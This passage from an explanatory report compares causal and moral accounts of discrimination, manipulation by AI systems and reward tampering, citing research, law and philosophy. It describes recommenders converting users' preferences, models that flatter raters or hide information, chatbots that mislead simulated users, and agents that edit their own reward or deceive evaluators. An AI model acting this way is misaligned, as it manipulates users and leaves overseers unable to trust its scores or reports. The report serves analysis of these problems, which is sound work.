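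He still thinks giving up on race as a cause would be a serious mistake. In a typical hiring case, the law lets an employer reject someone out of simple dislike. If changing an applicant's race meant changing everything about them, a court couldn't tell racial discrimination from dislike.

### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, doubt that this answers the original objection. If names, schools and neighbourhoods are all only signals of race, little is left of race itself except appearance and ancestry, and anyone who thinks race consists partly of social position already rejects that view. Mossé and colleagues also doubt that a name is ever an isolated signal, because it can change how an employer reads the rest of a résumé. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, better résumés improved the chances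 of applicants with White names more than those of applicants with Black names.

Their own solution uses two models at different levels of detail. They illustrate it with a bird trained to peck at red objects. The detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while the simpler one contains only red and blue. A rule called an alignment assigns each shade to a colour. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if these two procedures always give the same result:

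1. Change the shade, see whether the bird pecks, and translate the result into the simpler model.
2. Translate the change of shade into a change of colour, and make that change in the simpler model.

They agree here because the bird treats all reds alike. If it pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, the effect of an object becoming red would depend on the shade.

Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so one diagram containing both colour and shade would violate modularity. Putting them in separate models avoids the problem, because the colour model describes the same facts in less detail. Mossé and colleagues treat race as a similar summary of lower-level features, which may include appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position. On their account, race causes a rejection if changing those features enough to change a person's race would also change the decision.

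An audit study then measures the effect of race if

P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂)),

where the two résumés differ only in the name. Whether the equation holds is partly an empirical question. To use invented figures, suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" lowers the callback rate by 3 points. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, lowers it by 1 point, and making both changes lowers it by 7. If each change is enough to change the race most likely to go with the résumé, the effect of race could be 3, 1 or 7 points.

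Mossé and colleagues allow the two models to agree only approximately. This still requires deciding how to combine the different effects and how much disagreement is acceptable, and they acknowledge that both decisions depend partly on what makes discrimination wrong.

Someone also has to choose whom to compare, because causal abstraction can represent different comparisons but can't determine which one matters. In *Bostock*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2020, an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired, and found none.

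An experiment can hold a feature fixed even if that feature is part of the category. For example, sending a man and a woman to interviews in identical skirts is a good test of how employers treat men who dress unconventionally, though a poor test of how they treat typical men and women.

Under this approach, if choice of department is part of gender in the admissions example, no indirect path runs from gender through department to admission. The arithmetic stays the same, so a researcher using the detailed model can still change only how the committee identifies the applicants, which lowers men's admission rate by 0.05, or also change their departments, which lowers it by 0.17. But the dispute is now about which parts of gender the comparison should change, rather than which paths from gender are forbidden.

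Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would prefer to ask how the category itself would change if its parts changed. Mossé and colleagues show that this can be a causal question too. In their example, a child named Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. To answer the second question, the researcher first changes the alignment, the rule for which features make someone a child.

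For race, this means imagining a society in which race has a different meaning, and it is hard to say how an employer there would behave. The test in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) changes unjust social processes instead of race, but it has a similar difficulty. The paper concedes that we cannot imagine removing segregation without "unraveling the entire social fabric".

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied three causal discovery methods to the same income data. Paths relevant to fairness were present, absent or unresolved depending on the method. Better evidence might settle which paths exist, but not the moral disagreement about which mediators are legitimate.

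Describing discrimination in terms of causal paths therefore works reasonably well for experiments that change the name on a résumé, where the experimenter can list what changes and what stays the same. It works much less well for face-to-face interviews, and even worse for studying the effects of race across a whole society.

### Whose preferences count

A person's opinions are easier to separate from the posts that influence them, because the posts come first and a company can assign them at random, then survey users. The difficulty is in choosing which opinions to use as the baseline, which a designer must do for both the frozen user model and path-specific objectives.

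Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a model for studying this choice. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, so that the person's judgements can change as well as the world. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of cognitive states, which cover anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
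- a set A of actions that the AI can take
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, which measures how the person in that cognitive state would judge the step from s to s′

A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens while they are in another. Someone has to choose which state's judgement counts at each step before the AI has a definite objective to maximise.

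In their main example, an AI decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a believer, and doing nothing makes him a sceptic again. As a sceptic, Bob gives 10 to a day without conspiracy theories and −100 to a day with them. As a believer, he gives −100 to a day without them and 100 to a day with them. If Bob starts as a sceptic, the totals over three days are:

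| Whose judgement counts | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is when judging each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The AI should leave Bob alone if the standard is his original preferences, but convert him under either of the other two standards. A recommender rewarded for clicks roughly follows the middle row, because users click on what they want at the time. Converting Bob subtracts 100 on the first day, but each later day adds 100 instead of 10, so the incentive to convert him grows with the length of the period.

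An AI that acts on a person's original preferences may try to keep them from changing, even though those preferences look like the safe choice. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he first uses the AI. By his original preferences, it should show him conspiracy theories every day and win him back if he ever loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Designers could instead use the preferences Bob would have had without the AI's influence. He would have been a sceptic from the second day, so the AI should show him conspiracy theories on the first day and then stop.

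Uninfluenced preferences are those that this AI has not influenced. Friends, advertisers and other recommenders may still have shaped them, and Bob may be better off without these preferences. A designer who defers to them also gives up the chance to help someone improve on them, which may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example that has the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. Diana is lying on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only these can give both answers.

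The astronomy lecture and the polarising post posed the same problem for a rule against influencing preferences. In the cases of Bob and Diana, the problem also arises for every general rule for weighing a person's preferences at different times.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule requires every version of the person who could result to consider the AI's policy at least as good as inaction. For both Bob and Diana, only inaction meets this requirement. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, which is what she wants when tired.

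A recommender has no inactive option, since whatever it shows may influence the user. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive option, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

A designer also can't avoid the choice by including the person's cognitive state in the state of the world and using a single reward function. The most natural way to do this judges each day by the person's preferences on that day, which is the middle row of Bob's table. Carroll and colleagues also prove that any of these rules can be written as an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function, provided the state includes the full history. A designer who chooses a single reward function can therefore decide whose preferences count without anyone noticing.

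Rewarding an AI according to a person's original preferences doesn't guarantee that the person will keep them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and once he is a poet, he hates it. The AI gets no reward for changing his preferences, but it can't give him what he originally wanted without changing them.

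To tell Bob's case from Diana's, a designer would have to know how their preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people who give different answers to moral questions at different times. Their later answers may deserve more weight if they have thought harder and formed a more settled view, but random variation is better treated as noise. Even if designers knew what caused a change, they would still need a view about which causes are legitimate.

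Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about being influenced. This would help if Bob consistently said that he never wanted an AI to convert him. But after being converted, Bob might be glad that it had happened, and the designer would again have to choose between his preferences before and after the conversion.

Sometimes there may be no earlier preference to protect. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people construct preferences through interaction as well as revealing them. Someone planning a first garden may have no opinion about roses until an AI system asks, so the frozen user model would contain no preference about them. A designer could ask what the person would have wanted after a conversation with somebody else, but the answer would depend on who that was and how they asked.

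A causal diagram can accurately show that an AI system changes what people want, but every choice of baseline favours one version of the person over another.

### Reward programs and human judges

A reward program stored in a file is the easiest of these variables to separate, because its contents are definite and changing them doesn't change the work being scored. Suppose a robot cleans four rooms, worth one point each, and then edits the program to double every score. It receives 8 points, but an unedited copy of the program would give 4 for the same work, so the other 4 points are the effect of the forbidden path.

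The scoring process may also include a camera and the person who maintains the program, but once designers have listed the parts, they can usually replace or test each one separately.

Human judgement is much harder to separate in this way. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function, informally, as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person's judgements at the time. Such a method picks up more than the person's values. It might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who has just eaten doesn't like breakfast.

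A better method could in principle correct for mistakes and passing moods, but Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work showing that behaviour alone generally can't reveal both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. The same chess moves could come from a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Judgments from fully informed, unbiased people would avoid the problem, but no such people exist. A designer who wants to let an agent inform its judges without changing their values therefore has no reliable way to measure the judges' beliefs and values separately.

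Judges also have to read an answer before they can rate it, so they learn what it contains and are exposed to any flattery or false confidence in it at the same time. An engineer can show new work to an old copy of a program, but cannot consult a copy of a judge who has read the answer without being affected by it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles the last row of Bob's table, because people give their ratings after the answer has influenced them. The model can then get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

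Freezing a reward model trained on these ratings prevents tampering with the model but does not remove the effect of flattery on the ratings. To remove that effect, the developers would need to know how the raters would have judged the same answers if they had not been flattered, which cannot be recovered from a stored copy of the reward model.

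## Intention, effect and harm in the three wrongs

Influence along a forbidden path can be accidental, and it can leave the person affected no worse off. Definitions of discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering treat such cases differently, as do the applicable laws.

### Barring an effect or a motive

Path-specific fairness limits an effect, so a college can violate it even if nobody there wanted race to matter. A path-specific objective limits only the agent's motive for changing the delicate state, which the agent can still change while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such an objective from training an agent to avoid influencing the state or to keep it constant.

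In the earlier case, the polarising post is more popular and hardened opinions don't affect tomorrow's clicks. The path-specific objective gives the polarising post 1.1 clicks and the neutral post 1.0, so the recommender shows the polarising post and the user's opinions harden. This choice passes the motive standard, because the recommender would choose the same post if his opinions couldn't change. It fails an effect standard that requires his opinions to end up where the neutral post would have left them. Even a recommender that picks posts at random can fail an effect standard if users come to like whatever they see.

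Someone can also intend to discriminate without having any effect. Suppose a warehouse manager adds a lifting test to keep women out, but every woman who applies passes it. The test changes no decisions, so there is no effect to forbid, though most people would still think badly of the manager.

There are practical reasons for using different standards. A college makes its own admissions decisions, so it can adjust its policy until the forbidden effect disappears. A recommender influences its users with almost anything it shows them. To limit that effect, its designers would have to specify how much change is acceptable and in which direction, the kind of judgement path-specific objectives are meant to avoid. But a standard based on motive would offer weak protection against discrimination. A bank that uses postcodes to predict defaults may have no interest in anybody's race and still turn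 away most applicants from one racial group.

### When an agent intends an outcome

Farquhar and colleagues take their idea of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The basic test is whether the agent would still prefer its action if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. Let u be the agent's utility, a the action it chose and a′ an alternative. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in a set O if, for at least one relevant alternative,

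E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′, with O as a would have left it)],

and no smaller set of outcomes within O satisfies this.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis because of an inheritance, and going to jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is 10% (an added figure), planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis wouldn't plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and he would still plant the bomb, so her death is a side effect.

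The definition refers to a set of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient. Suppose each death were worth 50 to Louis and planting the bomb were worth 80. He would plant it even if one person were certain to die anyway, because doing nothing would then be worth only 50. He would decide against it only if both were certain to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

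The same test works for the recommender. In the original two-day example, the polarising post earns 1.2 clicks. The neutral post would earn 1.3 if the user's opinions were going to harden anyway, so the recommender intends to harden them. In the version where the polarising post is merely more popular, it earns 1.1 clicks. The neutral post would earn only 1.0 even if the opinions were going to harden anyway, so the hardening is a side effect.

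Farquhar and colleagues simplify this by treating influence as intentional whenever the agent has an incentive to control a variable and does influence it. But an agent can meet both conditions without intending the influence. Suppose the polarising post gets 0.6 expected clicks today, but hardened users click at a rate of only 0.45 tomorrow. Showing the post still gets more clicks over the two days, 1.05 against 1.0 for the alternative. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because it would get 1.1 if it could show the post without hardening them. It does harden them, but only as a side effect of getting today's clicks, so it doesn't intend to by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

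Intention also depends on how the modeller divides events into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death. A company could similarly defend a feed that keeps people watching by making them angry. If the model has separate variables for attention and distress, only holding their attention counts as intended.

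A person can deserve blame for an outcome without intending it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative was costly:

blame = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

The larger N is, the less the extra cost of an alternative reduces blame. Suppose one feed has a 30% chance of hardening a user's opinions and another has a 10% chance, a difference of 0.2. If the second feed costs $1 million more and N is $4 million, the blame for choosing the first is 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15. The probabilities needn't be the ones the agent believed. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug is judged by the probabilities that a doctor who had read them would use. A company can also be held responsible in this way for side effects it should have foreseen.

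### A later definition for AI agents

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in how the 2018 paper extends its definition of intention from variables to particular outcomes. The 2018 definition counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. Suppose a recommender earns reward when people watch, and earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but can't influence whether users fall asleep. The 2018 definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice affects that outcome. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can affect.

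They also prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive: a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. This is awkward for discrimination, because an applicant's race comes before the decision, so an employer can't intend it. An employer who dislikes working with women can intend to have fewer of them on the staff, because his choices affect that number and he cares about it. But an employer who rejects women only because he thinks they will leave sooner needn't care about the number, so he can decide because of sex without intending anything about sex in this sense.

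Intention also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good service. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, half the users like comedy and half like drama, and a recommender can either match their tastes or show everyone addictive content. Both policies get everybody to watch, and by the same test, the recommender intends them to watch in both cases.

Since it's hard to inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues propose testing its behaviour instead. The experimenter makes the outcome certain and sees whether the system changes what it does. In their test of GPT-4, someone with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When told that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get the person medical attention.

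The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence may have done more than make that outcome certain. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

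The definition also leaves out what lawyers call indirect or oblique intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance doesn't need the passengers to die, but many legal systems would still treat him as a murderer because their deaths are almost certain. By analogy, a company that knows its feed will radicalise some users might count as intending to radicalise them, even if doing so brings in no extra money.

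### Four criteria for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four features that definitions of manipulation use in different combinations:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
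- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

Researchers can apply all four without assuming that the system has a mind, but the criteria often disagree:

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While trying random actions in training, a system stumbles on a hidden trick that earns reward and hurts the user | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A maths tutor, rewarded for results, orders exercises so that students gain confidence | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
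| A chatbot makes a user feel guilty for leaving, and he sees what it is doing but stays | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |

The random trick seems too accidental to call manipulation, which is an argument for requiring intent. But if intentional influence were enough, the tutor would be a manipulator, even though it has to influence its students to be useful.

The guilt trip tests whether manipulation must be covert. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats covertness as a likely prerequisite. On its view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, reply that people can be aware of emotional manipulation while it is happening. They seem to be right. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice.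 The chatbot's user can close the app, so his case isn't coercion, and it isn't ordinary persuasion either.

Harm is also a difficult criterion because influence that bypasses a person's judgement may harm nobody. For example, many more people register as organ donors when the form registers them unless they opt out, which works through inertia rather than reasons. Someone who still objects to this default has to count the bypassing of judgement as a harm in itself, and then the harm criterion adds little to the others.

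Even an ordinary harm, such as worse health, can belong to one path and not to the whole. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, define the direct harm of a treatment as the share of people it would make worse off if the mediator stayed as it would have been without the treatment. The indirect harm is the share whom the change in the mediator then makes worse off. Let 1 be a good outcome and 0 a bad one, and suppose there are two equal groups:

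| | No treatment | Treatment, mediator unchanged | Treatment, mediator changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody ends up worse off than without the treatment, so the total harm is zero. But the direct path harms the first group and the indirect path harms the second. If the treatment is a social media feed and the mediator is the user's opinions, the second group consists of users who would have benefited from the posts if the posts hadn't also changed their opinions. They would have no grounds for complaint under a rule based only on whether the service left them worse off.

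No trial can measure these harms exactly, for the same reason as in the AZT example. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of people do well without a treatment and 60% with it. The treatment may have harmed nobody and helped 10%, or harmed 40% and helped 50%. Yan and colleagues therefore calculate the range of harm that the data allow. Information about the people in the trial can narrow this range.

Reward tampering doesn't have to harm anyone. If a robot cleans every room and then doubles its own score, its owner still gets a clean house. The robot has nevertheless tampered by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' definition, because it interfered with the scoring program in a way the designers had assumed it wouldn't. The definition doesn't require intent either, so it seems to cover a robot that corrupts the program by accidentally spilling water on the computer.

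### Discrimination in US employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against someone "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court's majority took this to mean that sex is a cause of a decision if changing the worker's sex would have changed it. Sex doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one.

This kind of claim, called disparate treatment, does require intention, but not hostility towards men or women. The majority reasoned that an employer who fires gay workers may want only to exclude gay people, but to do so he has to treat individual workers differently according to their sex. "Intentionally" here describes how the employer reaches his decision, not an outcome he is trying to bring about, so neither formal definition of intention covers it.

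Another doctrine, disparate impact, requires no intention. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Court found them unlawful regardless of the company's intent, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

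An employer can defend such a requirement by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In causal terms, this is much like declaring a variable resolving. A lifting test that excludes more women than men may be lawful for warehouse work, but probably not for a desk job. Even a justified requirement can be unlawful if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves the same purpose with less impact.

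The federal government has largely turned against the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In July 2026, the Education Department decided to treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission had also cut back its use of the doctrine (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed withdrawing guidelines that have helped employers check their hiring practices for decades (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

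These actions leave the 1991 law in force, because only Congress can repeal it. Workers can still sue an employer whose hiring software excludes their group based on schools or addresses, but they can expect less help from federal agencies.

### Manipulation in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The main ban applies when:

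1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "objective or effect" mean that a distortion can count even if nobody aimed at it. Under the Act's preamble, the company needn't have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback without anyone planning it. On this reading, "purposefully" has little of its ordinary meaning. The reading does fit the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which learned to mislead simulated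 users without being told to.

Franklin and colleagues wrote about the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which already had most of this wording. They proposed using incentive, intent and covertness to identify purposefully manipulative techniques. They also wanted the ban to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what someone wants now and affect their decisions only much later. The Act as adopted still refers to behaviour, so a recommender that hardens someone's opinions breaks this rule only if the change leads to a decision that causes significant harm.

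The harm condition excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. If an AI system told the traveller that the last train had gone, he would lose only the price of a taxi. Harm can also build up too gradually for anyone to attribute it to a particular decision. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harms that accumulate, but doubts that it will prevent those caused by months of conversation with a chatbot. For example, a chatbot might reinforce a depressed user's low mood through many exchanges that each seem trivial.

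US employment law requires much less harm. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker transferred because of her sex must show some harm to the terms of her employment, but that the harm need not be significant.

### Reward tampering and the law

Neither Title VII nor Article 5 specifically addresses reward tampering. Article 5 may apply if an AI system manipulates people to tamper with its reward, but a robot that edits its own score with no people involved does not distort anyone's decision.

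Franklin and colleagues' proposed definition of deception comes closer. It includes a system that behaves differently while someone is evaluating it, and their example is the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. But it also requires that significant harm be likely, and the adopted Act doesn't contain it. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some severe reward tampering would fit that description, but most wouldn't.

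Laws against tampering with measurements offer a better comparison. US federal law forbids resetting a car's odometer with intent to change the mileage it shows. Financial regulators prohibit trading that gives a false impression of supply and demand, and so of the price. A trader who does this resembles an agent that feeds false information to a sound reward function, because the market still computes a price in the usual way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The British rule would be easier to apply to a trading program that learned by trial and error to distort prices, since a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the program, or anyone behind it, had intended.

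## Moral reasons for forbidding a path

A landlord refuses to rent a flat to a woman because he dislikes her religion. She follows that religion because her parents taught it to her, so a causal path runs from their teaching, through her faith, to his refusal. But it would be strange to say that he discriminated against her because of her parents' teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* uses a case like this as an objection to defining discrimination in purely causal terms. A causal graph of the case would include an arrow from the teaching to her faith and another from her faith to his refusal, but explaining why people object only to the second requires a judgement from outside the graph.

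Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, and concludes that nobody can detect it without a moral theory. Weinberger (2024), in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, explains her point with college diplomas. Suppose a diploma means something different to employers depending on its holder's race. Two applicants of different races who both have diplomas then don't have identical qualifications, but an employer who treats them differently still discriminates. On Weinberger's reading, that conclusion depends on a view about how employers should treat people, which no neutral claim about the effects of race could replace.

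### What is wrong with discrimination

Suppose a manager fires a woman because he dislikes women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that this is wrong because of the harm it does, especially to people who are already badly off. One firing may do little harm to women as a group, but many such acts across a society keep them at a disadvantage.

This explanation has trouble with a variation on the case in which the woman soon finds a better-paid job, the manager convinces everyone that he fired her for poor work, and the position of women in general doesn't change. The firing seems to harm no one, yet the manager still seems to have wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the manager has only shown a bad character. Richard Arneson suggests another reply, that a general rule against discrimination prevents so much harm that people should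 follow it even when breaking it would do none.

Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for someone's personhood. In his view, the manager shows this disrespect when he deliberates, by giving the woman's interests less weight because of her sex, which is no reason to do so. This is disrespectful even if she ends up better off and he doesn't believe that women are inferior. The main objection is that a person's reasons may not affect whether an act is permissible. For example, someone who rescues a drowning man in the hope of a reward still does the right thing. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known recent defender of that principle, makes an exception for discrimination.

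Deborah Hellman argues that firing the employee for her sex demeans her because of what it expresses, whatever the manager privately thinks. Employers have a long history of treating women as inferior, and the manager has power over her. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be bizarre but not demeaning. Sophia Moreau doubts that power is necessary, since a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group. Another objection is that social meaning may not matter by itself. A tourist who innocently uses a local slur and hurts nobody doesn't seem to have done anything wrong.

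Moreau thinks we can fail to treat people as equals in several ways. One is to keep their group in a lower social position, and another is to deny them something they need to take part in society as equals. She also thinks people have a claim to deliberative freedom, which means being able to decide where to live or work without always having to treat a trait such as race as a disadvantage. Critics reply that this freedom depends on social position, because people have to consider a trait in every decision only if it meets with hostility almost everywhere.

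The choice between these theories affects which paths are forbidden. Suppose an employer fires everyone shorter than 5′10″ without considering sex, and far more women than men lose their jobs. Eidelson doesn't count this as discrimination, because sex plays no part in the employer's reasoning, though he accepts that there can be good reasons to outlaw such a rule. Arneson and others who focus on harm can condemn it on the same grounds as the deliberate firing. Moreau sees it as a kind of negligence, a failure to give women's interests the attention they deserve. Hellman thinks that using such a rule is a separate wrong when it compounds an earlier injustice, as when an employer selects staff by education in a society that has given some racial groups worse schools.

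Likewise, Eidelson's theory gives a college little reason to close the path from race through schooling to admission, whereas Hellman's could give it a strong one.

### What is wrong with manipulation

Many philosophers have said that manipulation bypasses reason, but plenty of innocent influence does too. Someone who dresses up for a first date, for example, hopes to make an impression that one evening's clothes can't rationally support. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, avoids this difficulty by treating manipulation as an attempt to move someone away from one of three ideals: that her beliefs be true and relevant to the matter in hand, that her desires follow what she thinks she has most reason to do, and that her emotions fit the situation.

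In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. It's Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks so that she'll give his preference more weight than it deserves. He tells her nothing false, and she already knows what he wants. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight also appeals to the emotions, but isn't manipulating the listener.

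Noggle judges the direction of the influence by the influencer's own view of what is true and appropriate, just as a lie depends on what the liar believes. A sincere racist who spreads racial fear therefore isn't manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse. The definition fits a company that knows its posts make people angrier than the facts justify, but it is hard to apply to a recommender that has no view about what its users ought to believe.

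According to Noggle, people have certain goals, such as believing what is true and acting on their best reasons, simply because they are rational and moral agents. He argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator tries to thwart those goals and so treats the other person as less than a person.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. They object that it undermines autonomy by leading people towards ends they haven't chosen or making them act for reasons that aren't their own. In their example, a psychiatrist targets people suspected of being depressed with an advertisement that could be entirely true, and shows it at the times of day when they seem to feel worst.

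Hansel's sulking is a problem for this definition because Gretel can see that he is sulking. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence. That seems unlikely for nagging, which works by being noticed. The link to autonomy is also disputed. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

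Sophie Gibert takes the more radical position that manipulation is not wrong in itself. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right, which may differ from case to case. If Gibert is correct, there is no single moral reason for forbidding manipulation, and we are unlikely to find one that also covers discrimination and reward tampering.

### Whether reward tampering is a moral wrong

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define reward tampering but don't offer a moral theory of it. On their definition, an agent that tampers breaks a condition its designers relied on when they trusted the reward. This gives the designers good reason to worry, because they can no longer infer from a high score that the agent has done its work. It doesn't follow that the agent has wronged anyone, since a kitchen scale with a sticking needle also breaks a condition the cook relied on, and the scale hasn't wronged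 the cook.

A human example comes closer to a moral wrong. The philosopher Joel Rudinow imagines a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to a hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. Like an agent that tampers with the inputs to its reward, the man gets what he wants by feeding false information into a rule that then operates as written.

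He has deceived the officer and made the psychiatrist act against her judgement, and he may have taken a bed that somebody else needed. These complaints all come from people. Suppose instead that a robot that exists only in a sealed simulation doubles its own score, and the computer deletes the run before anybody looks at it. The robot has tampered with its reward by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' definition, but nobody has a complaint.

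The harmless firing is different because the manager disrespected a real woman, even though she ended up better paid. The closest human equivalent to the simulated robot is someone who cheats at solitaire. The researchers might have had reason to complain if they had read the score and believed it, but then the simulation wouldn't have been sealed.

A failed attempt to defraud people is still wrong, so an attempt to deceive the designers may be wrong even if it never reaches them. This is plausible for an AI system that understands what its designers want and sets out to deceive them, but much less plausible for one that found the exploit by trial and error and doesn't know that designers exist. Reward tampering as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define it covers both cases, so at most some of it is morally wrong.

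### Using a person merely as a means

Three ideas look promising as a common reason for all three prohibitions. Each has been defended in print for at least one of the wrongs, or draws on a theory of one. This report extends each idea to all three wrongs for comparison, and the philosophers who inspired the ideas are not responsible if the extension fails.

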